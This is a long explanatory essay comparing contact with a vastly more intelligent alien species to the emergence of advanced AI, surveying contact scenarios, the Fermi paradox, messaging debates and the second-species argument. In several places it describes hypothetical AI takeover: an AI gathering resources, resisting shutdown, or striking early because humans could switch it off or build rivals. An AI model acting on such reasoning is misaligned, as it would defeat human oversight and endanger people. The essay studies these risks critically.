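# Long-run consequences of contact with a vastly more intelligent species

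## The thought experiment and its two versions

Two fields that mostly work separately ask what would follow from contact with a vastly more intelligent species. Scholars of extraterrestrial life ask what an older civilization might do to humanity after finding it, and AI safety researchers ask nearly the same thing about machines. Much of the difficulty lies in the decades and centuries after the first meeting, when people would have to share the world with something that reasons, plans and invents far better than they do.

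Contact means any way another intelligence affects humanity, from a detected signal to sharing a planet. The newcomers are the more capable intelligence, and the residents are the existing population, which in the main question is humanity. The newcomers come from outside in the arrival case and develop on Earth in the emergence case, where the usual candidate is AI.

Nobody has observed an extraterrestrial civilization in some six decades of listening. People assume that one would be far ahead of humanity because humans have had radio for little more than a century, and a civilization that can signal or travel between the stars has probably been able to do so for much longer. The emergence case doesn't need this inference, because people are deliberately building systems that might become vastly more intelligent than humans and can watch them improve.

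### Thirty aliens with an IQ of 300

In autumn 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight used the arrival case to make a point about the emergence case. *Y'all are over-complicating these AI-risk arguments* criticised a chain of reasoning common in AI safety, which runs roughly as follows. Engineers will struggle to give an AI the goals they intend. High intelligence can go with almost any goal, a thesis philosophers call orthogonality. Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown, and an AI that does this well enough gains a lead that nobody can reverse. A sceptic can reject any of these steps.

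In Dynomight's replacement, as readers described it in a Hacker News discussion that Frontpage carried in October 2025, thirty aliens are on their way to Earth. They have an IQ of 300 but no technological advantage, they breed at about the human rate, and no more ships are coming. Dynomight argued that anyone who sees no risk at all in advanced AI must believe their arrival would "definitely be fine".

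One reader saw some potential concerns but no threat to civilization, because there were so few aliens and their machines were no better than ours. Another replied that this technical parity would be temporary, and that in ten years the aliens might be designing computer chips and running the company that sells them.

A third commenter pointed out that two probabilities are in play, and writing them down shows how little Dynomight needs. Let A be the appearance of AI with such abilities, and B serious harm to humanity from it. Then

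P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where the last term is the chance of harm given that the AI appears. If neither factor is zero, the product is not zero either. Somebody who gives each factor 1 percent gets a risk of one in 10,000. Somebody who gives each 50 percent gets one in four. Both accept Dynomight's argument in full, and they could reasonably want very different policies.

In a thread under the essay, where Dynomight was also answering questions, a commenter called ethan_heilman liked the simple framing but found the choice between zero and non-zero risk too black and white, since everything carries some risk. He wanted to know how large the danger is and over what period, what it would cost to reduce, and how it compares with other dangers that AI might help to reduce. He compared the problem to breeder reactors, nuclear plants that produce more fuel than they consume. They make it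 easier for nuclear weapons to spread but also supply energy that would limit global warming, so they have to be judged on their net effect.

Heilman's own forecast was that the aliens would probably be fine for about two hundred years, with the risk rising as their population approached roughly 100,000. In the short term, he thought they would probably help with several more immediate dangers. Over two hundred years, humans would probably modify themselves until the two sides were roughly equal in capability.

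Heilman gave no derivation for either number, but his claims clearly depend on one another. The aliens multiply while humans catch up, and he expects humans to finish catching up at about the time the aliens become numerous enough to matter. If he had put the catching up at four hundred years and changed nothing else, his forecast would contain two dangerous centuries. The claims therefore have to be judged together, and the optimistic reading requires humans to catch up on schedule.

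Dynomight agreed with most of this. The blogger replied that the minimal argument was fine as an intellectual exercise, but that anyone who wants to use it to advocate a particular policy has to compare risk with reward, as Heilman said. Dynomight thought the risk was large enough to justify significant spending, but added that the minimal argument does not imply this.

In the same thread, Dynomight discusses whether to strengthen the scenario by letting the newcomers multiply quickly or improve themselves. Dynomight found both additions plausible but left them out, preferring the scenario that is hardest to dispute, even if it might not be the most likely. Some people would object that AI cannot "reproduce" in the relevant sense, because it needs enormous computing resources and there are physical limits on how fast anyone can build more. An AI at the level of IQ 300 might also appear only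 at the end of a long process of self-improvement, when going further requires new hardware and human help. Leaving out the additions is a sensible way to win agreement that some risk exists, but it also leaves out growth rates, on which Heilman's forecast mostly depends.

Dynomight also conjectured that the disagreement about AI risk is really over A, because people who accept that AI with an IQ of 300 might appear are almost always at least somewhat worried. Heilman technically fits this pattern, since he is somewhat worried, but he takes the aliens as given and still expects two good centuries. He disagrees with more alarmed people only about B and the timing.

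### What an IQ of 300 can mean

Taken literally, the number has almost no meaning. Psychologists use IQ to rank people against a reference population. They set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. A score of 300 would lie

(300 − 100) / 15 ≈ 13.3

standard deviations above the average. If scores followed the normal curve that far out, about one person in 10⁴⁰ would reach it. There are about eight billion people. One of the Hacker News commenters put the present ceiling at about 196, and the arithmetic agrees to within a point or so, since the top scorer among eight billion should stand about 6.3 standard deviations above the average. Adding everyone who has ever lived moves the ceiling only to about 201. Nobody has measured a person at 300, and nobody could write a test for it in the ordinary way, because there would be no one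 to calibrate it on.

Reported IQ scores above 200 come from tests that give erratic results at the extreme. The Mega Test, a common source of these scores, allowed only one attempt. One celebrated scorer took it twice under different names, answering 42 of the 48 questions correctly the first time and 47 the second.

Reading the number as an amount is also a mistake, because IQ gives positions in a ranking. A person with an IQ of 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as an average person, and an alien at 300 is not three times as intelligent. Another commenter suggested reading "300" as twice as smart as the smartest human. This conveys the intended impression, but "twice" is no better defined than the score.

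"Capability gap" is a safer term than IQ. It means the difference between newcomers and residents in the ability to reach goals by reasoning, planning and invention. Observers can see this gap without a test by noting which side solves a problem both are working on, foresees the other's moves, or invents something the other copies. The term also applies to aliens and machines, for which human norms don't hold.

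The psychologist Steven Pinker denies that intelligence is a single quantity that extends from animals through humans to machines. In his view, any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that different abilities tend to be correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. Across generations of AI models, those that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

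The evidence from AI is the weaker part of this reply. Each generation of models has improved on the last in nearly every way, and any two abilities that both improve over time will correlate across generations whether or not they share a cause. Still, a lead in the abilities that decide contests of planning and invention would be enough for a capability gap, even if the newcomers did not lead at everything. Pinker's remark about experiment applies to any newcomers, who would need time and equipment to find things out. The second-species argument, which starts from human dominance over other animals, concerns how far a lead in capability offsets small numbers.

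### How arrival differs from emergence

An alien species would arrive with goals shaped by its own history, and the residents could not influence those goals beforehand. AI developers, by contrast, choose the training data, decide which behaviour to reward and test the results before release. How well they use this opportunity depends partly on their incentives. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told Fortune (2026) that somebody with stock options who wants to get to a trillion dollars quickly would double down and build a huge computer. He said somebody interested in the future of humanity might place many bets in the hope of developing better beings.

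Several Hacker News readers thought the bigger danger was newcomers with no goals of their own, who obey whichever company or government controls them. That danger is real, but it comes from how humans use power, and it could arise even if humans never lost control of an AI. The main question is about newcomers who pursue goals that no human group chose for them.

The aliens and AI also depend on different things. Thirty aliens need food and shelter, which Earth can easily supply. AI needs chip factories, power stations and data links across oceans, and one commenter thought that a world war or a collapse of society would end it within months. Another view was that most people depend on much the same infrastructure and would die too. Commenters also discussed whether people could switch AI off. Companies are building it into systems that people cannot do without, so switching it off may come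 to mean switching off those systems as well. As a small early example, commenters cited OpenAI's attempt to retire GPT-4o, which the company reversed when users protested. A sceptic answered that players had also persuaded a games company to revive an old version of World of Warcraft, and that nobody considers the game superintelligent.

The newcomers' need for the residents' labor probably protects the residents only until the newcomers can do the work themselves. According to MIT Sloan, Hinton supposed that AI "may keep us around for a while" to run the power stations, but perhaps not after that.

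The aliens and AI differ most in how they reproduce. Dynomight's aliens have children who must grow up and learn. An AI model is a file, and anyone with enough hardware can run another copy with all the original's knowledge. Copies can also share what they learn afterward. Hinton said in 2023, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it" (Fortune, 2024). A model also isn't lost when the machine it runs on fails. Hardware is then the only limit on the number of copies. The physical limits that Dynomight mentioned make growth slower and more expensive, but they do not tie it to anything like a human generation. Heilman's figure of two hundred years may or may not be right for aliens, but applying it to AI requires a separate argument.

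The best-known story about warning time comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An early version appears in a 2014 article that Stephen Hawking wrote with Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* imagines a superior civilization announcing that it will arrive in a few decades, and asks whether humanity would answer that it will leave the lights on. In Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the aliens email that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and get an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office and will respond on its return. Will Henshall reported in TIME that Russell later said humanity had "returned to the office", after more than 30,000 people signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause on giant AI experiments and governments began to listen.

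The story works as a reproach, but it gives the residents an arrival date, which the emergence case lacks. Robin Hanson's review, Overcoming Bias' *Russell's Human Compatible*, quotes Russell's book as calling the arrival of superintelligent AI inherently unpredictable. Russell's own guess was about eighty years, longer than his aliens' travel time, though he allowed that it could come quite suddenly if only a single conceptual breakthrough was missing. Five years after the book, *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a far shorter horizon. The institute's researchers were uncomfortable ruling out the arrival of AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if it had not arrived within two decades.

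There may be no clear moment of landing either. In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, Hinton said in 2023 that it was as if aliens had landed and people had not quite realized it "because they speak very good English". But emergence allows a kind of preparation that arrival does not, because researchers can examine today's models as closely as they like. A Hacker News commenter argued that nobody can prepare for superhuman minds without a blueprint of their biology, or at least a related species with an IQ of 50 to study, and thought AI lacked any equivalent. Today's models are a fair candidate for that related species, though researchers cannot assume that later models will resemble them. Hinton's comparison of current AI to a cute tiger cub, in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), reflects this worry.

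The two cases can also overlap. Wim Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, argues that any advanced civilization humanity meets is likely to be artificial. Such a civilization would combine the most troublesome features of both versions: goals that no human helped shape, and the ability to multiply by copying itself.

### Whether the alien analogy misleads

Many critics of the analogy start from the fact that people make AI. *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion* (2025), a blog post, calls the comparison flawed because humans will have chances to shape AI that they would never get with an alien civilization. A Hacker News reader objected that the word "alien" recalls a century of invasion stories and so makes AI seem menacing without any argument that it is. He preferred to compare AI with nuclear weapons, which humans also made and then handed to elected politicians.

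Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, has a reply to the main point. He said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that AIs are "grown rather than crafted". Developers run a process that adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the model's outputs score well, rather than writing its aims into it line by line, and they learn what the model is like afterwards. Soares holds that AIs already behave in ways that nobody asked for or wanted, and that developers have very little ability to make them care about good things. On this view, making AIs gives people less say over them than the word "made" suggests.

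In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) dispute that trained AIs will be fundamentally alien. Their view has some merit. Language models learn from an immense body of human writing, which a species from another star would not have done, and one Hacker News commenter observed that even the models' failures look humanlike. But a mind can learn to talk and reason like people without coming to want what people want, and its fluent English is poor evidence about what it wants.

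The objection therefore succeeds against part of the analogy, because humans have an influence over AI's goals that they would not have over an alien's. Whether that influence is precise enough is a question about training methods that the thought experiment cannot settle. Dynomight's argument still holds, since it needs only some chance that the influence falls short. The analogy also understates the danger in one respect, because thirty slow-breeding aliens are much less worrying than software that anyone with the hardware can copy.

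### The emergence case by December 2026

In 2022 critics could still point out that the language model GPT-3 failed at sums such as adding one trophy to two. By October 2026, Alexander wrote, an internal OpenAI model just beyond GPT-6 had solved Navier–Stokes, a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow. People inside the laboratories had also begun to use the vocabulary of the thought experiment. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published an essay called "An Alien Mind". In the same week news came that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, was leaving the industry because he feared that the laboratories were racing to build self-improving systems beyond anyone's control. Coxon thought that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Alexander thought that AI had yet to surpass human intelligence,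 but saw no compelling argument that progress would stop just short of that point.

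## Ways contact could help or harm humanity

Most writing about contact considers a single scenario, usually one that suits the writer's hopes or fears. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) collects as many scenarios as possible and sorts them by whether they would benefit humanity, make no difference to it, or harm it. The harmful scenarios include both intentional and unintentional harm.

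Baum and colleagues listed more harmful outcomes than any other kind, but they did not estimate probabilities, and they warned that having many harmful scenarios does not make harm likely. For example, dividing "the newcomers attack" into eating people, enslaving them and conquering them adds two scenarios to the list without making an attack more probable.

### Why so much depends on what the newcomers want

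Baum and colleagues expected any extraterrestrials who contacted us to be more advanced than humans, because humans acquired radio so recently. Even a civilization younger than ours would need better technology to make contact, since humans have not yet managed interstellar travel or conversation. Humans would almost certainly lose a fight with such extraterrestrials, but the extraterrestrials could also solve many human problems if they cared to. The outcome would therefore depend mainly on what they wanted.

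Other technological species are probably much older than ours. Rocky planets in the galaxy are about 7 billion years old on average, and Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce a technological species. Crawford (2026) points out in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* that if Earth is typical, other such species have an average head start of 2.5 billion years.

Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, suggests that technology levels off, with no further leap as large as the harnessing of electricity, so a civilization a billion years older than ours might be only moderately more advanced. He cites the decline in "disruptive" papers and patents and the fall in American energy use per person since 1979 as signs of slowing. He also thought AI was far from general intelligence, a view that is harder to defend now than it was in 2025. Even if technology does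 level off, humans have not reached that plateau, and visitors who had crossed interstellar space would still have a useful lead over us.

The scenarios make different demands on the newcomers' goals and on the kind of contact:

| Scenario | What the newcomers must want | What kind of contact it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Mere detection | Nothing in particular | A signal or object that humans recognize as artificial |
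| Cooperation | To talk or to help | Messages that both sides understand, or a visit |
| A threat overcome | To harm humans | An attack that fails |
| Invisible newcomers | To hide, or nothing to do with humans | None that humans notice |
| Noticed but unimportant | Little that affects humans | A dull signal or a tiresome visit |
| Selfish harm | Only their own good | Ships or weapons that can reach Earth |
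| Universalist harm | A general good that humans seem to obstruct | Ships or weapons that can reach Earth |
| Disease or invasive species | Anything | Living organisms that reach Earth |
| Accident | Anything | Machines or physical effects that reach Earth |
| Dangerous information | Anything | A message that humans decode and use |
| Demoralization | Anything, including human welfare | Enough exposure for people to compare themselves |

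### Good and neutral outcomes

Baum and colleagues counted detection alone as a modest benefit. It would settle whether humanity is alone, and it might change human thought, as Copernicus did, without much altering world politics. Some religious believers might feel harmed because their faith gives humanity a unique place in the universe. Baum and colleagues answered that such beliefs are already false if other civilizations exist, detected or not. That is true, but believers would be distressed only once they heard the news. The more serious worry is that humans would fight each other over how to interpret the discovery or what to reply.

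The first civilization that astronomers detect may also be a strange one. About a third of the stars visible to the naked eye are giants, although fewer than one star in a hundred is in that state, because bright things are visible from farther away. Kipping (2025), in *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, applied this bias to civilizations. If they spend a small fraction η of their total time in a "loud" state, the ratio of loud to quiet detections is roughly

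N(loud) / N(quiet) ≈ η × (L(loud) / L(quiet))^(3/2),

where L is the power they give off. The exponent arises because the distance at which a source is visible grows with the square root of its power, and the volume of space within that distance grows with its cube. If η is one in a million, loud civilizations dominate the detections once they are more than 10,000 times brighter than quiet ones. The brightest display humanity could manage would be a global nuclear war. The first detection might therefore show a civilization in the middle of a disaster, and people should not take it as a guide to how newcomers in general behave.

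Cooperative newcomers might start with mathematics and physics, which both sides would share, and then explain how to survive dangerous technologies or cure diseases. Baum and colleagues were less confident that alien knowledge would help with human social problems. They also listed scenarios in which humanity benefits by defeating the newcomers, as when microbes kill H. G. Wells's Martians, and then studying the captured machines. They thought these scenarios unlikely, which follows if the newcomers are far more advanced than humans.

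Detecting the newcomers would itself benefit humanity, so contact would be neutral only if humans never noticed them or if some drawback roughly cancelled the value of the discovery. Newcomers might hide on purpose and watch Earth as a nature reserve, an idea known as the zoo hypothesis. They might also pass through without hiding, and humans would notice them about as much as a sea anemone notices a diver photographing it. If humans did notice them, their broadcasts might be old entertainment and military chatter, or they might be refugees who need help and have little to give. Neutrality can be temporary, since hidden observers may be waiting for humans to reach some milestone before they act.

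### Selfish and universalist newcomers

Baum and colleagues divided newcomers who intend harm into two groups, based on what the newcomers value for its own sake. Selfish newcomers value only their own lives, happiness or achievements. Universalists value something, such as life or happiness, equally wherever it occurs.

Selfish extraterrestrials might want Earth's materials, or they might want to remove a future rival, spread a religion, or keep humans for amusement, as people keep performing sea lions. These motives are more plausible than the familiar ones of taking food or slaves. Carl Sagan argued that a society able to cross interstellar space should already have met both needs with synthetic food and machines, and that it might not even be able to digest Earth's organic molecules.

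Universalists, who count a human life as fully as one of their own, would protect humans only while humans were an efficient way of producing whatever universalists value. Suppose they want as many lives as possible, and the matter and energy that now support eight billion people could support eighty billion of some other being. Because they are impartial, they would not favor humans for already living here. They would replace humans with the other beings, since this would produce far more lives even after subtracting the human deaths.

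A universalist who values civilizations might attack humanity to protect the others. The argument takes several steps:

1. Fast-expanding civilizations tend to destroy the ones they meet.
2. Humanity is expanding fast and has already wiped out many species on its own planet.
3. Nobody can persuade it to change.
4. It will be harder to destroy once it has spread.

A universalist species would therefore strike early, for the same reason that states have fought preventive wars. Baum and colleagues thought humanity might now be entering the dangerous period, because greenhouse gases are changing Earth's atmosphere in a way that distant astronomers could measure. They considered this a reason to cut emissions, but accepted that there are much stronger ones.

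The third step is the weakest. A species able to destroy humanity from another star could probably also warn it or confine it to the solar system, and a species that values civilizations should prefer either to destroying one. The absence of an attack so far is weak evidence of safety. Oxygen in the atmosphere has made life on Earth detectable for hundreds of millions of years, apparently without provoking an attack, but the signs of industry have traveled only about a hundred light years.

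### Harm that nobody intends

A disease from another biosphere could be worse than any on Earth. Pathogens that are both highly contagious and highly lethal are rare here, partly because they run out of hosts, but an alien microbe would not have gone through that process in humans. However, the epidemics that followed contact between human societies spread within one species, whereas a microbe that evolved elsewhere may be unable to use human cells at all. It might still destroy crops or livestock, though the same incompatibility could protect them. An invasive alien species could also cause damage, or it might settle into a niche that no organism on Earth uses and do no harm.

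A vastly more intelligent species could harm humanity by accident even if it shared no biology with humans. It might destroy humanity while doing something unrelated, much as people have destroyed species they did not know were there. It might also lose control of self-copying probes, a physics experiment or its own AI. Baum and colleagues thought it extremely unlikely that a runaway AI's goals would happen to suit humans.

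Information can do damage across any distance. A message might carry something like a computer virus, or instructions for a device whose purpose its builders misunderstand. Even an honest description of alien diseases, sent as a warning, could help somebody on Earth make one.

Contact could also demoralize humanity. Baum and colleagues observed that contact between modern and Stone Age societies has usually ended the less technological one, and they thought humanity might collapse culturally when confronted with far superior technology and ways of living. This could happen even if the newcomers were friendly and left people free to refuse their knowledge, so considerate newcomers might reveal themselves slowly.

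*From Extraterrestrial Microbes to Alien Intelligence* (2025), which argues for more searching, is more hopeful. It disputes the old assumption that people would panic, and draws on social psychology to suggest that an encounter with outsiders could lead people to think of themselves as "Earthlings" first. It also concedes that direct research on reactions to intelligent aliens is very limited. Even if people stayed calm in the weeks after an announcement, they could still lose confidence in their own institutions and work over generations, as in the demoralization scenario.

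### Whether old civilizations would be peaceful

Baum and colleagues gave two reasons to expect extraterrestrials to be cooperative. The first is that aggressive civilizations may tend to destroy themselves, so the old ones would be those that gave up aggression. The second comes from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that no one seems to have reached Earth even though the galaxy is old enough for a civilization to have crossed it many times.

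A steadily spreading civilization could fill the galaxy in 1 to 100 million years, and the galaxy's disk is about 10 billion years old. Because we have seen no sign of one, many people conclude that no other civilization exists. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, concluded only that no civilization has kept up exponential growth. On Earth such growth eventually exhausts the resources it depends on, and they cited Easter Island as a society that probably suffered as a result. Other human populations, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, have grown slowly or not at all. Civilizations elsewhere may therefore have grown too slowly to reach Earth, or grown fast and collapsed. According to the 2011 analysis, those that survived would have learned to use their own resources sustainably and would have little need to take anyone else's.

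This argument has an exception that seriously weakens it. A "maximally expansive" civilization grows as fast as it sustainably can, using each new star system carefully before moving on to the next. It never collapses, and when it reaches Earth it probably takes what is there. A society that has lasted a long time must have managed its resources well, but perhaps only for its own benefit. Baum and colleagues distinguished people who protect ecosystems for human use from those who protect them for the ecosystems' sake, and only the second attitude would protect Earth.

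A civilization could also limit its growth at home and still spread through the galaxy. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) imagined colonists who launch one ship every 10,000 years from each settled system, at about the speed of present-day space probes, and never improve their technology. Because stars drift past one another, new ones keep coming within range, and the colonists fill the galaxy in 100 million to a billion years, even if the population of each colony doesn't grow. Living sustainably speeds up the process, since colonies that last longer launch more ships. The galaxy would stay empty only if every colony of every species refrained from expanding forever, and Wright and colleagues called the assumption of such uniform behavior the "monocultural fallacy".

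Expansive civilizations are also the ones that residents are most likely to meet in person. Suppose that 99 civilizations each keep to one star and another occupies 10,000. The expansive one then holds about 99 percent of the occupied systems. So the sustainability argument might be wrong about most visitors even if it is right about most civilizations.

If Wright and colleagues are right, the silence is better evidence that technological life is rare than that it is peaceful. Crawford also leans toward rarity, because he thinks the only serious alternative is deliberate hiding and doubts that many independent civilizations would all follow the same rule to hide.

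### Turchin's ranking of the dangers

*Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) classifies the dangers by three possible answers to the Fermi paradox. If humanity is alone, something prevents civilizations from appearing or lasting, and it may still threaten humanity. If others exist but humans have not observed them, they might arrive as a wave of self-copying machines moving at nearly the speed of light, or send a harmful message. If they are already here, they could be hidden probes waiting for humans to cross some threshold, or they could be keeping humanity in a kind of zoo or running a simulation in which humans live.

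Turchin and Denkenberger considered the absence of aliens the greatest danger, because it suggests that civilizations like ours usually perish before they spread. They ranked passive listening second. A hostile message could contain a language lesson in pictures, a promise of advanced technology, plans for a simple computer, and a program to run on it. The program would be an AI that learns quickly and keeps its senders' goals. They thought listening was more dangerous than sending because radio telescopes can pick up signals from perhaps ten billion times as many stars as human messages could reach. They ranked an invasion by living aliens near the bottom. Even if one happened at some point in Earth's history, the chance that it would happen this century is about one in 40 million. They also doubted that aliens would bring disease, since small probes are a more practical way to travel than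 ships full of organisms.

Much of this ranking follows from their assumptions. They expected fewer than one civilization per galaxy, which makes messages to nearby stars almost harmless. They inferred the danger they put first from silence rather than from any form of contact, and that danger is smaller if life or intelligence rarely arises. The listening scenario requires somebody to build the computer and run the program, although one person would be enough once the message was public.

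### The dispute over sending messages

People have deliberately sent messages into space since 1962, when they aimed the first at Venus. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the dispute over whether they should. Douglas Vakoch, a supporter of messaging, argues that other civilizations may be waiting for someone else to speak first. Opponents reply that a message reveals Earth's position to listeners whose intentions nobody knows. They add that the senders have no mandate from the rest of humanity and will be long dead if the consequences arrive in a thousand years. Supporters can point out that radio leakage and the atmosphere already reveal Earth, at least to neighbors with good telescopes.

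The most pessimistic case against messaging is the "dark forest", named after a novel by Liu Cixin in which civilizations hide like hunters and shoot whatever they find. Naudé presents it as a game. If Earth stays silent, both sides get 0. If Earth broadcasts, the other civilization can ignore the signal, reply or strike. Both sides also get 0 if it ignores the signal or replies. A strike destroys Earth and gives the attacker a gain λ, the value of never having to fear humans. Since λ is greater than 0, the other civilization strikes, so Earth does better by staying silent.

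The zeros do most of the work here. Let b be what the other side could gain from a friendly exchange, and c the cost of a strike, including the risk that it reveals the attacker to a third party, which Naudé acknowledges. The other side then strikes only if

λ − c > b.

Nobody knows any of these numbers. The model shows that fear alone could produce an attack, but it cannot show that an attack is likely.

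*Strategic Communication Protocols for Interstellar Objects Using a Threat-Communication Viability Index* (2025) objects to unprompted messages because recipients might read them as curiosity, but also as a cry for help, a deluded belief in human superiority, or naivety. It proposes sending a first message only in emergencies that threaten humanity's existence.

Borisenko (2026), in *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, wants humanity to seek contact. He argues that an aggressor has to face all its neighbors together, so civilizations that defend one another should outlast hostile ones and come to dominate the galaxy. He thinks such a civilization almost certainly exists within 100 light years and could warn humanity about the usual ways young civilizations fail. He proposes listening for a laser beacon that shines for about a day once a decade,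 and then answering it. He therefore disagrees less with opponents of broadcasting than with Turchin and Denkenberger, who fear that listening is dangerous.

Borisenko's near-certainty depends on his assumption that cooperative civilizations have already spread through the galaxy. The peaceful network he describes also destroys dangerous expansionists, and he counts careless expansion by a young civilization among the rare failures that threaten the rest. The network might put humans in that category, which is much the same danger as the universalist's early strike.

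Existing rules do little to settle how humanity should handle contact. The International Academy of Astronautics has had principles for handling a detection since 1989, and *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) describes their latest revision. Under the September 2025 draft, nobody should reply to a confirmed detection until international consultations have finished, though the strength of that clause was still under debate. The clause covers only replies, and Vidal and colleagues found no policy that limits messages sent without any detection. Crawford adds that the principles are voluntary and unenforceable, and he has little confidence that the United Nations, as it now stands, could decide on behalf of humanity.

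### Which scenarios apply to AI

Djorgovski (2025), in *Imagining the Alien*, argues that people mostly base their ideas of aliens on human history, with its conquests, slavery and gods, and that AI is effectively an alien intelligence made on Earth. People can make the same mistake about AI, since a machine need not have a conqueror's motives. Whether a contact scenario also applies to AI depends on whether it relies on the newcomers' biology and journey or on their goals.

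The risks of disease, invasive species and predation do not apply to AI, because software brings no organisms with it. An AI might design a pathogen or help a person do so, but that would be a weapon or a misuse. Detection alone also matters less, since people know they are building AI, and no interstellar distance delays or weakens contact.

The scenarios about goals apply to AI almost unchanged. An AI might want materials and energy for its own purposes, or it might serve some general good and calculate, like the universalists, that it could produce more of that good without humans. It would also have a more immediate reason than distant aliens to strike early, because humans could switch it off or build a rival. It could also cooperate with humans, or demoralize them without any ill will.

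Two of the alien accidents could also happen without aliens. In the 2011 analysis, an alien civilization loses control of its AI and humanity suffers as a bystander, whereas in the emergence case humans build the AI themselves. In Turchin and Denkenberger's scenario, a hostile message leads people to run an AI whose goals they did not choose, but developers could also do this without receiving a message.

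The argument that old civilizations are peaceful does not apply to a new AI, because it relies on the civilization having survived for a very long time.

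## Whether higher intelligence makes up for small numbers

Newcomers whose goals conflict with ours can do harm only if they can get their way, and at first there would be very few of them. Dynomight's thirty aliens would have no better weapons than ours, and each would face more than 250 million people. Many writers expect intelligence to make up for such odds, because humans dominate the other animals without being the strongest or the most numerous.

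### The second-species argument

Richard Ngo named this the "second species" argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Ngo reasons that humans control the world more than any other species because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. He expects that AIs will eventually do the tasks that maintain this control better than people can. If the AIs don't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the same worry about whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines.

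In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) gives a short version of the argument, which he uses when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk. AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and that is scary. He calls this "very far from airtight logic". It also assumes that the second species is more powerful, which is the point in dispute.

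A longer version, in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, sets out the steps:

1. When humans and other animals want the same land for different purposes, humans usually prevail.
2. They prevail mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
3. If another "species" appears with abilities superior to theirs, humans will therefore lose control over the future, and the future will lose most of its value.
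4. AI will become that species.

To apply the argument to an alien arrival, we replace AI with aliens in the last step. The third step needs further premises, because losing control is disastrous only if whoever takes over wants something bad for humans. Ngo separately adds the premises that the AIs pursue large-scale goals on their own and that those goals conflict with ours. He claims only that all this has a significant chance of happening unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it.

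The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom AI Impacts quotes, illustrated the link between intelligence and control by asking why chimpanzees have not flicked humanity's off switch. He answered that humans can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent AI would be much better at this.

### Elephants, moths and calculators

The AI Impacts page also lists objections, including that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them in any obvious sense. Katja Grace, the page's main author, made the same point about gnats in an earlier essay, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022).

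Elephants and moths seldom compete for the same things, so comparing them is a poor test of whether intelligence brings control. A fairer test would compare two species that compete for the same land, such as elephants and human farmers. In those conflicts the more intelligent side usually wins, despite being much weaker. Still, the comparison with moths seriously weakens the idea that every step up in intelligence brings more control. Without such a pattern among other animals, the argument rests on humans alone, and one case cannot show which human trait made the difference.

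The second-species argument needs only a narrow kind of dominance, the ability to prevail when two species want incompatible things. Humans may not dominate in other senses. Noema's *Giving Up On Humanity And Finding Ourselves* suggests that visiting aliens might not rank *Homo sapiens* as the top species. By weight, plants make up most of life on Earth, bacteria come second, and humans hardly register.

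Another objection is that "cognitive abilities" is too broad a term, since a calculator is better than every human at arithmetic but has no power over anyone. Ngo's wording avoids this problem because he refers only to the tasks by which humans maintain and exert control, which presumably include strategy, persuasion, organization and invention.

The AI researcher Shane Legg defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Under that definition, more intelligence is always an advantage, but a commenter on Ngo's essay wanted to leave whether it is one open as a question of fact. If "more intelligent" just means "better at getting its way", the second-species argument is true by definition and we learn nothing from it. The capability gap covers only what newcomers achieve by reasoning, planning and invention, so they could have a large gap and still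 lose to a species with more members, weapons or allies.

### Knowledge that no single mind holds

The most serious objection is that human power comes mostly from knowledge and tools that people pass on. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American of this century. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob benefits from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, and from banks and instant messages that let him coordinate with strangers. Grace thinks human-level intelligence without this inheritance achieves very little, such as "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes."

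Intelligence also seems to make only a modest difference among people who share the same inheritance. Grace cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than an average person. A mind twice as clever as any human could buy a larger share of the technology that everyone uses, but that technology would not be twice as good. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest scientist of his time.

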